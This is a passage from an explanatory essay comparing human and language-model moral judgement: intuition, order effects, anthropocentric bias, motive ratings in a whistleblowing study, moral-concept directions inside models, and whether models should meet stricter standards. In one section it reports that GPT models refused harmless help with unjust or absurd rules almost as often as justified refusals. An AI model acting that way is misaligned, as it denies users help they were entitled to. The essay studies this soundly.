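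The dilemma is also a problem for the parity argument. May defends the fourth premise by arguing that irrelevant influences on people are small, but the second premise says that people show the failing to a degree comparable with models. The second premise is false if a model's failing is much larger than the human one. If people were as easily swayed as Mistral, the second premise would be true, but May could no longer defend the fourth. The parity argument is therefore safest where the irrelevant influence is small in both people and models, but the critics' complaint is also weakest there. The argument can also work for a large influence that may be relevant, such as the preference for inaction.

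### Intuition as learning from experience

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, rejects the view that intuitions are automatic, push-button reactions, citing neuroscience research suggesting that the brain's system for feeling and emotion learns flexibly. In one of his examples, an invented defence lawyer senses during a murder trial that her careful, detached style is not reaching the jury. She speaks from the heart instead and wins. Her feeling drew on long experience that she could not have explained at the time.

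Railton makes a similar point about Julie and Mark, who he says were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. People who condemn them but can't say why may have learned from experience how such risks tend to turn out.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, agrees that intuitions are largely learned, and has moved away from his earlier suggestion that the reaction to pushing is innate. But he argues that learning produces good intuitions only if the learner has good data (experience of cases similar to those it will have to judge) and a good trainer (feedback that matches the values we hold).

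He illustrates the limits of learning with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. If someone feeds the rat until it has no appetite and then puts it back, it may go on pressing. Experience has attached a good feeling to the pressing itself, and the rat is not working out what the lever will bring. Greene calls this "model-free" learning, because the rat relies on no internal model, or map, of what leads to what. (The term has nothing to do with language models.)

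Greene suspects that the reaction to the footbridge case arises in much the same way. Pushing people from high places nearly always does harm, so it feels wrong even in a story where it would save five lives. He thinks intuitions give fairly good advice about everyday cooperation within a group. He trusts them much less in disputes between groups, because each group may train its members to feel that its own side is right.

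Railton accepts that intuitions can be only as good as the experience behind them. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* goes further, arguing that philosophers may not appeal to an intuition without giving some reason to trust it, however sophisticated the learning that produced it. This is close to what Sinnott-Armstrong asked for. Railton explains how an untaught and unexplained reaction could be wise, but someone still has to check whether the experience behind it was good.

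Greene's conditions apply quite directly to language models. Training might count as learning from experience, though most of that experience is other people's writing rather than the results of the model's own actions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real-life dilemmas and found that the models agreed with people where most people agreed with one another. Where people were divided, the models did not reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. This looks like Greene's limit on human intuition, although a model that fails to reproduce a disagreement has not necessarily given a wrong answer.

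There is also some evidence of bad training. The training that turned Llama into a chatbot seems to have caused its lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas, which presumably nobody intended. A defence that blames bad training would be easier to check for a model than for a person, because developers with access to the records can examine the model's training text and feedback, whereas nobody can recover the full history of a person's moral education.

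### Intuitions educated by earlier reasoning

In *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions*, Sauer (2017) agrees with Haidt that conscious reasoning seldom produces a verdict directly. He argues that reasoning helps people acquire, maintain and correct the intuitions that do. May's example of people who become vegetarians for moral reasons fits this account, since they are more likely to find meat disgusting. Their disgust at a plate of beef may be immediate, but it depends on reasoning they did earlier.

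In Sauer's view, an experiment that examines only the moment of judgement will miss much of the reasoning behind it. But people also absorb intuitions without reasoning about them, and later reflection may not remove them. Singer observes that people who no longer accept Christianity as a moral authority may still feel as their parents and teachers did about abortion, suicide and euthanasia.

If a person's own reflection is what educates an intuition, moral philosophers ought to have some of the best-educated intuitions of all. Demaree-Cotton's review contains two awkward results for this idea. In one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's dilemmas, the order of the cases shifted the answers of philosophers with doctorates in ethics by 21 percentage points, compared with 11 for people outside universities. (In a second dilemma of the same kind, the ethicists showed no significant shift.)

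The other result, from Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), concerned a man who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53% said he was obliged to shoot when the man was "Jim", and 19% when he was "you". Among philosophers, the figures were 9% and 36%, so the wording moved them in the opposite direction. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change from "Jim" to "you" is morally irrelevant, since readers know far more about themselves than about Jim. Even if the change is relevant, the two groups can hardly both have responded to it correctly.

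Sauer's defence could apply to a model if earlier reasoning had shaped its immediate verdicts. Its training text includes a great deal of human moral argument, and developers can also train a model on its own chains of thought. To show that this training had educated the model's intuitions, a researcher would have to compare its immediate verdicts before and after. A good chain of thought in one conversation does not support the defence, because it usually leaves the model unchanged for the next one.

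### May's two burdens of proof

When May defends human judgement, he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, complaining that they often raise the possibility of moral error when they need to demonstrate it. But when he writes with Haas and colleagues about models, they put the burden on anyone who credits models with competence. He told UAB Reporter that talk of moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

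Most of this difference is defensible. May supports his claim that people are competent with experiments in which their verdicts depended on consequences, intentions and the difference between acting and failing to act. He also cites a pooled analysis, by Feltz and May, of more than 100 studies with over 24,000 participants, which found that whether a harm was a means or a by-product had a small effect. The same pattern in a model would be weaker evidence of competence because of the facsimile problem, whereas most of the human participants had presumably read little about trolley problems.

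Haas and colleagues also criticise models because some gave different, and occasionally opposite, answers when the same question was open-ended instead of multiple-choice. May dismisses order effects in people because they are small. He can do that and still object to inconsistency in models as long as the effects in models are larger, which they often have been when the form of the question changed. If a model's verdicts proved as steady as people's, he would have to drop this objection to it and rely on the facsimile problem.

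May's opinion of current models is harder to reconcile with his defence of people. If good tests do not yet exist, the reasonable position is to suspend judgement. UAB Reporter writes that May "does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence", which may mean only that he is suspending judgement. If he means that they lack moral competence, he needs to provide the kind of demonstration that he asks of those who would debunk human judgement.

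## Whether the same failure means the same thing in a person and a model

The third premise of the parity argument is that a failing that is evidence of shallowness in either people or models is evidence of it in both. This premise is false if the same mistake can have different causes in people and in models.

Suppose Marta and Owen take an oral exam in Spanish. Marta lived in Madrid for ten years, but she mishears several questions because of roadworks outside. Owen speaks almost no Spanish, but he found the examiner's list of questions and memorised good answers. Owen may well get the higher mark.

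They can also make the same mistake. The examiner asks where they went last year, and both describe what they did last weekend. Marta misheard the end of the question, while Owen recognised the word for "last" and recited the answer to a different question. The examiner can't tell from the mistake alone which of them can speak Spanish. If he rephrased the question, Marta would probably correct herself and Owen still wouldn't understand.

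### Slips in people and incapacity in machines

Psychologists accept that a good result doesn't prove competence and that a bad one doesn't disprove it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply both cautions to people but almost always apply only the first to language models. Researchers may therefore treat an error as a slip when a person makes it but as proof of incapacity when a model does. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference suggests anthropocentric bias unless someone can justify it. They suspect it comes from a reasonable wish to avoid the opposite mistake of treating chatbots as human.

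Freire and colleagues infer incapacity from error when they treat models' failures as evidence against "robust moral competence". If robust competence means judging well under all sorts of disturbance, then failing under disturbance counts against it in people as well as models. But such failures don't show that the capacity is missing altogether.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the neglected possibility that something outside the capacity under test may have caused the failure. They describe three ways this happens in models, and each has a plausible counterpart in the moral research.

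| Cause of the failure | Example outside morality | Possible moral counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The task demands an unrelated skill | Models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities they give to the sentences | Huang's models had biases in yes/no answers but gave fairly steady decisions in their own words |
| The model does too little computation | A model filled a gap in a sentence wrongly after a few internal steps and correctly after more | Unpleasant texts affected Qwen3-4B much less when it reasoned first |
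| Another process interferes | A network had learned a general method for clock arithmetic, but answers it had memorised earlier still got in the way | Chatbot training seems to have given Llama 3.1 its lean towards "no" |

Researchers have mistaken such failures for a lack of ability before. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had not. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

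An interfering demand excuses a failure only if it is independent of the capacity being tested, as answering questions about grammar is independent of following grammar. Coping with the label "(A)" instead of "Case 1" is plainly no part of moral judgement, so a model that fails because of it may still judge well. But recognising that "leaking" and "telling" can describe the same act is arguably part of judging that act, so a person or model misled by the wording has failed at some of the task itself.

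Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model which succeeds by a method unlike ours isn't really competent. Competence depends on how well the method extends to new cases. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but a model that had learned a general method could, even if no person has ever used that method.

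Defining competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions suits arithmetic better than morality. For moral competence, Haas and colleagues require answers to depend on the morally relevant considerations. A model could in principle predict correct verdicts from a text feature that has no moral relevance. Its method would be general as long as the feature kept predicting the verdicts, but the model would not be morally competent under Haas and colleagues' definition. An unfamiliar process is acceptable under either definition, provided that the right considerations affect the result.

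### Measuring machines against an inflated picture of people

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes a related bias that he had earlier named "anthropofabulation" in work on animal minds. People with this bias define a mental capacity in human terms and exaggerate how well humans exercise it. For instance, researchers have compared children tested on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees tested with strangers behind Plexiglas. People who think human ability doesn't depend on comfortable surroundings are likely to miss the difference in testing conditions.

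Buckner finds similar comparisons in research on image-recognition systems. Critics mocked these systems for confidently labelling images that look like meaningless patterns. But the systems had to choose a label from a list, while people can normally say that a picture looks like nothing in particular. When people also had to choose from a list, they could accurately predict the systems' labels. Yes/no tests of moral judgement may create a similar problem by forcing a model to choose when it would otherwise qualify its answer.

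Buckner also separates what caused a decision from what would justify it, and argues that common sense confuses the two because we assume that people can see the causes of their own behaviour. He cites patients who invented reasons for their actions after surgeons had disconnected their brain hemispheres. A patient shown an instruction to walk that reached only the right hemisphere might get up and then explain, using the left, that he wanted a Coke from the kitchen.

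In another of his examples, researchers recorded people explaining their moves in the video game Frogger and trained a system to produce similar explanations for a machine player's moves. Users preferred these explanations to more accurate accounts of why the machine had moved. If people judge explanations this way, developers who train models on human approval may be rewarding the fault that critics complain of.

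Buckner's article sets language aside, so it is not direct evidence about chatbots. His charge also applies only to critics who assumed how well people do. It doesn't apply to Cheung and colleagues or Schröder and colleagues, who tested people on the same material as their models. Both groups found people less prone to the errors in question, though their comparisons have other weaknesses.

He is also suspicious of critics who say that a machine lacks "real" or "genuine" learning, because they can tighten the definition whenever a machine meets it. Critics could do the same with "genuine moral reasoning". They can avoid this by saying beforehand what result would count as success.

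### Why the same error might count differently

The best reason for treating human errors as slips is that we have other evidence of people's moral capacity. If a woman contradicts herself on a questionnaire about trolley problems, that one inconsistency can't outweigh what her friends may know about her. They may have seen her admit a mistake that nobody would have noticed, or feel guilty after breaking a promise. They may also have watched her learn, as she grew up, that a rule can be unfair.

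Millière and Rathkopf point out that experiments on people depend on many assumptions about how people usually work, and that we have no prior reason to think these assumptions hold for language models. They mean this as a warning against careless testing, but it also supports critics of machine moral reasoning. If a psychologist can call a person's error a slip only because of what she already knows about people, she can't automatically call a model's error a slip too.

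But this evidence is evidence of a wider capacity than the one in dispute. Freire and colleagues describe a strong sense of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and they conclude that current models lack it. They add that this leaves open how well a model can identify and use morally relevant information. A person's guilt and kindness are good evidence that she cares about morality, but weaker evidence that she weighs considerations well, since kind people can judge complicated cases poorly. Feelings may well help people notice what matters, but a critic would need to show that nothing else could do so.

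The critic can also cite the facsimile problem. A model that has read about the cases in a test may be in Owen's position, and that possibility weakens the evidence from its successes.

It is less clear what familiarity implies about failures. A model that has read about a dilemma many times and still gets it wrong may seem especially incapable. Or the memorised version may have misled it. If someone changes one important fact in the trolley problem, a model might give the standard answer to the standard case. That would be a serious error, but memorised answers interfered with the network's arithmetic in a similar way, and the model might judge an entirely new case better. Philosophers who have taught the trolley problem for years could make the same mistake. Haas and colleagues recommend using unfamiliar cases, which would help with both worries.

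### Similar verdicts with different motives behind them

People and models may interpret a case differently even when their judgements agree. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, studied this with a story about whistleblowing. A hospital doctor, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatment that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or tells the hospital's compliance department, a regulator, or a national newspaper.

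The human answers came from two samples that other researchers had collected, one of 125 people and one of 742. Each person read one ending and rated Dr Bauer's character and motives on six-point scales. The motives were duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and hostility towards a colleague. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models and collected 200 sets of ratings per ending for each of two versions of the story. They prompted each model to answer as a German member of the public of a given age and gender.

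This table shows the change in the average rating when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller sample, and the models read the same version of the story.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
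| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People and models all rated a doctor more favorably for reporting the fraud. Every model also rated the doctor who reported it as having a greater wish to help others, but people did not. People rated that doctor as more hostile, while the models' hostility ratings changed less, rising in some cases and falling in others. Across all conditions, models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and hostility 1.07 points lower.

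The ratings were also connected differently in people and models. The more hostile people thought Dr Bauer was, the worse they judged the doctor's character, even after Wu and Dreher controlled for the other motives and the ending. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and the difference narrowly missed significance in the fifth, Gemini.

A researcher who looked only at the character ratings could easily have missed all this. In the smaller sample, the correlations between the models' and people's average character ratings ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation used only four averages, one per ending, so a high correlation is weak evidence of agreement. Llama's correlation was 0.92, even though it rated the silent doctor and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08).

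The study partly supports the critic, because agreement about a person's character didn't bring agreement about the person's motives. If respondents can reach the same correct-looking verdict while viewing a case differently, they can probably reach the same mistaken verdict that way too. But Wu and Dreher say their results don't show how people or models reached their judgements, since each respondent rated motives and character together. They also used a single story and did not register their analyses in advance. The models were told to answer as a particular German, so a model might have described other people's opinions badly without judging the case badly itself.

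It is also unclear whether people read the doctor better than the models did. The story doesn't mention a grudge, so the people who saw more hostility in reporting went beyond the stated facts. They may know something about hospitals that the models missed, or they may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. People may have seen no greater wish to help in reporting because silence can also look helpful, at least to Dr Schmitt. Any difference from people is a defect for a researcher who wants to use models in place of human participants, but someone who wants a sound judgement has reason to call it a defect only if the people were right.

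Critics can forget this when they compare models with human averages. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* describes models' consistency from one dilemma to the next as "near-robotic" and anomalous by human standards. But we can't tell from human behavior whether that consistency is a fault or a virtue. It would be a fault if the models were repeating the same lofty phrases whatever the facts, and a virtue if they were applying the same sound principle.

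### Moral concepts inside the models

Ratings alone don't reveal the process that produced them, so some researchers have looked inside models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examines five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 open models. Seven of the models were trained only to predict text, and the other seven are versions of these with further training to follow instructions.

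As a model reads, each of its layers produces a vector. The researchers averaged the vectors for about 200 scenarios involving one concern, such as loyalty, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios:

loyalty direction = average(loyalty scenarios) − average(contrasting scenarios)

They could then measure how far any new text's vector pointed in that direction. They tested this on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern, and showed the models only the posts, not the labels. In all 35 combinations of a text-prediction model and a concern, the direction separated posts labelled with that concern from comparison material. The models had therefore learned these distinctions before anyone trained them to be assistants.

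The separation may be quite weak, however. At the stated minimum, a relevant post would score higher than a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also chose the layer that best separated the texts in each model.

In a more informative experiment, they next added or subtracted each direction inside the models while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted steadily in the expected way. For example, adding the loyalty direction made a model's answers favour loyalty more, and subtracting it did the reverse. So the directions can influence what the models say, which answers one of Millière and Rathkopf's warnings, that researchers may find patterns inside a network that have little or no effect on its output.

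The paper presents these findings as evidence against "moral mimicry", the superficial matching of language without a stable set of concepts behind it. They are evidence against imitation that only follows surface wording, but a skilled imitator would need moral concepts too. An actor who plays a priest convincingly must know what priests think is sacred, whether or not he shares their view. The experiment also used a questionnaire about values, so it doesn't show how a model weighs loyalty against fairness in a particular dispute, or whether its concepts stay the same when someone rewords the case.

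In Llama 3.1, these moral distinctions were present before chatbot training, but the lean towards "no" in dilemmas appeared only after it. This gives some reason to doubt that a model's errors show it has no grasp of morality. The later training may have interfered with something the model had already learned, but this is a guess, because nobody seems to have traced the lean to a process inside the model.

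### One reversed verdict and two explanations

Suppose Dina's father tells her that he is seriously ill, and she tells her brother. A judge says she did nothing wrong, but condemns her when the case is reworded so that she "leaked" the news to him.

One explanation is that the judge reasons from the facts but the word "leaked" disturbed that reasoning, perhaps by suggesting that her father had asked for secrecy. The other is that the judge imitates the verdicts that usually accompany such words and hardly uses the facts. Either would produce the reversal, so we need further observations to tell which is correct.

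| Further test | If a capable reasoner was disturbed | If an imitator was following words |
|---|---|---|
| Keep "leaked", but add in neutral words that her father asked her to tell him | The judge clears Dina | The judge still condemns her |
| Use the same two words in a case with an obvious answer | The verdict rarely changes | The verdict often changes |
| Allow more time, or a chain of thought | Reversals become rarer | The judge defends each verdict at greater length |
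| Show both versions together, then give a new pair | The judge settles on one verdict and treats the new pair alike | The judge may agree that the versions match, but the new pair produces another reversal |
| Look inside, where possible | The facts affect the verdict under both wordings | The loaded word affects the verdict and the facts barely do |

None of these tests is decisive alone. An imitator might recognise "asked her to tell" as a phrase that usually goes with approval, so the added fact should appear in several unusual forms. Some of these tests are harder to run on people than on models.

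Suppose, for illustration, that a capable reasoner would reverse the verdict 20% of the time and an imitator 60% of the time, whether the judge is a person or a model. An imitator is then three times as likely to reverse it. If we were 99% sure that a certain person was a capable reasoner, seeing the reversal should make us about 97% sure. If we gave a certain model a 50% chance of being one, the same reversal should lower that to 25%.

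On these numbers, the third premise is right that the error counts equally against both judges. It is wrong if it means that we must draw the same conclusion about both, because we started with different evidence about each. But then the critic can't use the reversal to distinguish the model from the person. The difference comes from the starting figures, so the critic has to defend the 50% on other grounds, such as the model's familiarity with the test material.

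The same error is also weaker evidence of incompetence in a model than in a person if even capable models often make mistakes because of a label such as "(A)" and capable people almost never do.

Further tests can soon outweigh the first error. Suppose a capable reasoner responds correctly to an added fact 80% of the time and an imitator 30% of the time. If the model that we left at 25% responds correctly to three such changes in a row, the chance that it is a capable reasoner rises to about 86%. If it misses all three, the chance falls below 1%. (This assumes that each change is a separate test, which is optimistic if they all resemble one another.)

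Existing studies include partial versions of these tests, and the results differ between models. GPT-4o-mini barely responded to small edits that reversed the meaning of a sentence. That fits a judge who follows the general sound of a sentence, but a reader who skipped over the changed letters would make the same mistake. The three newer models in the clinical study rarely changed their choices when a case was paraphrased but often did when the patient's preference changed, which is closer to what a capable reasoner would do. Zhu and Lazar think that papers claiming to show poor moral reasoning in models have overstated their results, and they may be right about models like these three. But the clinical cases stated the patient's values explicitly, and a model that uses a stated preference correctly might still miss one it had to infer.

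## Whether models should meet a higher standard than people

Bus drivers have to pass a stricter test than equally capable car drivers because they carry more passengers, so one mistake can injure more people. For the same reason, a hospital could demand more of a language model than of a new doctor before relying on its moral advice, even if the two reasoned equally well.

The parity argument concerns only whether models are shallow in how they reach their verdicts, compared with people. Setting a standard for models means deciding when to rely on them, so a critic can accept the argument in full and still want stricter tests for models.

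### How people judge machines

People already judge machines differently in some situations. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the second, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine could divert a train that was about to kill four miners, but the train would then kill one miner on another track. This table shows how many participants thought each decision morally wrong, according to a follow-up by Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*

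| Decision | Repairman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the train | 49% | 13% |
| Doing nothing | 15% | 30% |

In the follow-up, 199 people read a version in which the single miner's death was clearly the means of saving the others, because hitting him would slow the train. The difference in how people judged the man and the robot disappeared. About 36% condemned either one for diverting the train, and 16% for doing nothing. The miner's role may not explain the change, since the new story also spoke of miners who could be "saved" and the old one did not. The order in which people judged the man and the robot also affected their answers. Of the participants who had just judged a robot that did nothing, 35% condemned a man for doing nothing, compared with 14% of those who judged the man first.

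*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), a book by César Hidalgo and colleagues, covers a much wider range of situations, drawing on more than 80 experiments according to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022). The book's first principle is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* reports that judgements of machines depended almost entirely on the amount of harm, while judgements of people depended on harm multiplied by perceived intention. An accident involves a lot of harm but little intention, so people would judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver for the same accident.

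In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models share this harshness. In a scenario they wrote for the study, a supermarket's vehicle kills a pedestrian when it swerves to avoid another vehicle that suddenly changes lanes. Two OpenAI models and 259 Chinese participants rated, from 1 to 10, the blame deserved by either a human driver or an automated driving system together with its manufacturer.

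| Average blame | Human driver | System and manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |

The comparison sets one driver against a company and its product, so it isn't quite like for like. A company may deserve blame for selling a system that can't cope with a sudden lane change, even if a driver surprised by one does not. The researchers also asked about the responsibility of the driverless car alone in four other accidents. GPT-3.5 rated the car less responsible than a human driver in all four, and GPT-4 did so in two, whereas Americans in Hidalgo's experiments had rated it more responsible. The models therefore share the human bias only in part. These results come from 2023 and may not hold for current models.

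Such attitudes don't settle what the standard should be, because some of them may be mistaken, so we have to examine the reasons for them. Hidalgo's participants rated a driverless car's action as more harmful than a human driver's in the same accident, but an injury is no worse because a machine was driving. Other attitudes may rest on good reasons. Chu and colleagues suggest that harsher blame could express reasonable doubt about a new technology or create useful pressure to improve it.

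Copying public attitudes would also produce odd standards. In *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, Hidalgo (2021) reports that people judged machines more harshly than humans in scenarios involving physical harm, but rated human bias as slightly worse than machine bias in scenarios about unfair treatment, such as biased hiring. This does not mean hiring software may discriminate more than a recruiter. GPT-4 agrees with people about cars, but that adds little support for their view, since it may have learned the view from them. Most of these experiments also concern machines that act, and people may judge machines differently when they only give advice, although raters can also mark down an answer because it is labelled as coming from an AI.

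### The dispute over transparency

The closest precedent is an argument about explanations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge who explains a sentence gives reasons that a citizen can follow, but she does not describe what happened in her brain, and her reasons may be a rationalisation. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give explanations of the same general kind, and they regard routine demands to inspect an algorithm's inner workings as a double standard. They worry that such demands will keep powerful systems out of medicine and law, where those systems could do the most good.

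Some evidence supports this diagnosis. In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports the researchers' explanation that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Other philosophers defend a double standard. They argue that designers have a reason to make an algorithm more transparent than a person if they can do so at a reasonable cost. They cite the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's stability system pushed the nose down because it relied heavily on one sensor, which had malfunctioned, and investigators need to know this to prevent another crash. The kind of explanation people give for one another's actions, that the system "believed" the nose was too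 high and "decided" to push it down, would leave out the sensor. Engineers can also redesign an algorithm far more easily than anyone can alter a brain, and this control makes them more responsible for what the algorithm does.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, denies that placing a stricter demand on AI is a double standard. He judges every kind of decision-maker by how stable, uniform and safe its hidden processes are. People's hidden processes developed slowly and are similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data and for different goals. Hill thinks we should be just as wary of a new kind of human who varied as much and changed as fast.

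Hill seems right about uniformity, since even the newer models Huang tested did not all share one bias. His claim about safety is weaker. He says no human would choose to turn the universe into paper clips, a standard example of an AI causing disaster by pursuing a trivial goal, but many people have approved of slavery and massacres. His test also helps us decide only how closely to inspect a decision-maker, not what error rate to accept.

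Those who defend a higher standard for models that give moral advice have a practical point, because researchers can test a model's written reasoning by editing it. It seems reasonable to require developers to run these tests, even if people explain their own moral judgements no better than models do.

### One error in millions of conversations

A popular model can give the same bad advice to everyone who asks the same question, while a person's bad advice affects the few people who ask her.

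Lazar and two colleagues tested whether models would help users get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate as when refusal was clearly justified. Lazar thinks this probably comes from OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave. If he is right, a single company's policy has led its models to refuse help to many users who had good reason to break a rule.

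A defender can reply that people share errors too. A preference for inaction is common, and professions pass their mistakes on to new members. A developer can also correct a model's error for all its users at once, while a profession may take decades to correct its own. But somebody has to notice the error first. A person who consults several friends may get conflicting answers, a sign that at least one is wrong. If the friends have all consulted the same model, she loses that sign. She might get it back by asking different models, since their judgements differ. Claude and Gemini were better than the GPT models at telling bad rules from good ones, and Grok seldom refused even harmful requests.

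Repetition also makes some of the five charges more serious than others. A steady lean towards "no" pushes all users the same way, while a model whose verdict changes when someone rewords a question will give different users different answers, so its errors are partly scattered.

### Checks on people's lapses

People may need less coherence than models because, as Lazar argues, institutions and other people keep their lapses in check. He also mentions a "reasonable moral psychology", by which he presumably means the ordinary feelings that restrain us. If Farah, the head teacher, punishes an accident more severely than a deliberate throw, she can expect the pupil's parents to complain. In Haidt's model, too, much of the correction of a verdict comes from other people. But when someone consults a chatbot alone, there may be nobody else to object to its verdict.

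This argument compares a person whose surroundings provide checks with a model on its own. But a friend who gives advice faces few checks either, and a hospital committee could review a model's advice as it might review a doctor's. Lazar himself thinks developers may be able to build working equivalents of some human checks, and says his group is exploring this. The absence of checks is therefore mainly a reason to add them. Where nobody can add them, as in a private conversation, it is a reason to demand better judgement from the model.

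### Who answers for bad advice

A doctor who gives reckless advice can lose her licence, and a friend who does the same can feel ashamed and try to put things right. A model can write an apology, but it has no career to lose and often keeps no memory of the conversation.

Companies can be held responsible for their models. Fining a company could do more good than punishing one doctor if the fine leads it to correct the advice that millions of people receive. But it may be hard to trace a harm to a piece of moral advice. The user made the final decision, perhaps after leaving out important facts, and the company may not have known how the model would respond.

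Public expectations may add to the difficulty. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80% of participants thought a missile should be launched in a military dilemma, whether the decision fell to a human drone pilot or to one of two artificial agents. But they blamed people and machines differently, apparently because they were less likely to see the machines as part of a social structure. Users who see a chatbot this way may not look for anyone behind it to hold responsible for its advice.

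When blame after the event is unlikely to work, precautions have to come earlier. This is a reason to test a model more thoroughly before release than we would test a person before asking her opinion. But it doesn't follow that the model must make fewer errors than a person would in order to pass.

### Aiming higher than people

Lazar also argues that human limits should not restrict our ambitions for AI. Training in philosophy does not seem to remove order effects from people, but developers can at least try to remove them from a model.

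He wants more coherence because, if a model's judgements have to fit together, its justifications should better predict what it will do next, including in situations unlike those in its training. This matters more for a model that acts on a user's behalf than for one that only offers an opinion.

The reply to this argument is that a standard can be worth aiming for without being the minimum for use. A hospital can hope for a scan that never misses a tumour and meanwhile use the best one available. Retraining can also add faults, as it seems to have done with Llama 3.1. Room for improvement is a reason to keep working on a model, but someone who needs advice today has to choose between the current model and the other advisers she can reach.

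Lazar sets a still higher standard for AI systems much more powerful than today's. His group counts a moral view as reasonable if it is well argued and within a socially acceptable range, which includes some unpleasant views, such as a thorough libertarianism built on selfish non-interference. He thinks this is fine for ordinary people but doubts that it is good enough for a superintelligent system. He also opposes building one demanding account of the good into such a system, because that should terrify anyone who disagrees with the account. He would instead treat the system more like a state, limiting its power and requiring it to justify its actions in terms that the people under it could not reasonably reject. This standard is stricter because of the system's power, and a person with as much power ought to meet it too.

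### The cost of refusing a better adviser

A strict standard can harm people by keeping them from good advice. Someone who is not allowed to ask a model might instead ask a friend who always takes her side, or decide alone.

Suppose a thousand people face the same kind of private moral question. Each could ask a different human adviser, and each adviser independently has a 20% chance of giving seriously bad advice. Or they could all ask one model, which has a 10% chance of getting the question wrong and giving all of them the same bad advice.

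| | Human advisers | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number badly advised | 200 | 100 |
| Chance that nobody is | Almost zero | 90% |
| Chance that everybody is | Almost zero | 10% |

If bad advice harms only the person who takes it, refusing to use the model means that, on average, 100 more people get bad advice. The model's errors affect many people at once, but that doesn't make them worse for each person. If somebody spots a mistake early and the developer corrects it after 100 people have asked, the average number the model advises badly falls from 100 to 10.

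Now suppose that ten engineers notice the same dangerous fault in an aircraft, and each asks for advice about whether to report it. One report would prevent a crash. If each engineer follows a different, independent person who has a 20% chance of wrongly advising them to keep quiet, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all follow a model that gives everyone the same advice and is wrong 10% of the time, the chance is 10%. The crash is about a million times more likely with the model, even though the model is wrong half as often as a human adviser.

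That enormous gap depends on the optimistic assumption that the human advisers are independent. They may have grown up in the same culture or trained in the same firm. If there is a 5% chance that a shared belief, such as that loyalty to an employer comes first, leads all ten to advise silence, then the chance of a crash is at least 5%, and the model is at most twice as dangerous as the advisers.

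The argument for using the model also depends on the claim that it errs less than people do. Lazar believes current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. But much of his group's evidence comes from written cases where the author has already picked out most of the relevant facts, and he regards coherence across cases as unfinished work. It is also unclear what should count as an error when reasonable people disagree. One option is to count only advice outside the range Lazar calls reasonable, which would make errors rarer for both people and models.

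The right standard therefore depends partly on how people use the model. A woman deciding whether to lend her brother money again could sensibly ask a model that is wrong somewhat less often than her friends are, especially if she asks them too. An airline that sent every engineer's question to the same model would need that model to be far more reliable than any single human adviser, unless the airline also kept some advisers who did not consult it.

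## What a fair comparison requires

An airline can't tell whether a model makes fewer moral errors than the airline's engineers unless somebody tests both. The parity argument also depends on such tests, because its second premise is that people show a failing to a degree comparable to models. A human baseline is a set of results from people who did the same task as the model under the same conditions. Many studies have no human baseline, and others tested people differently from the model in ways that could explain the result.

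### Essays marked against a guide

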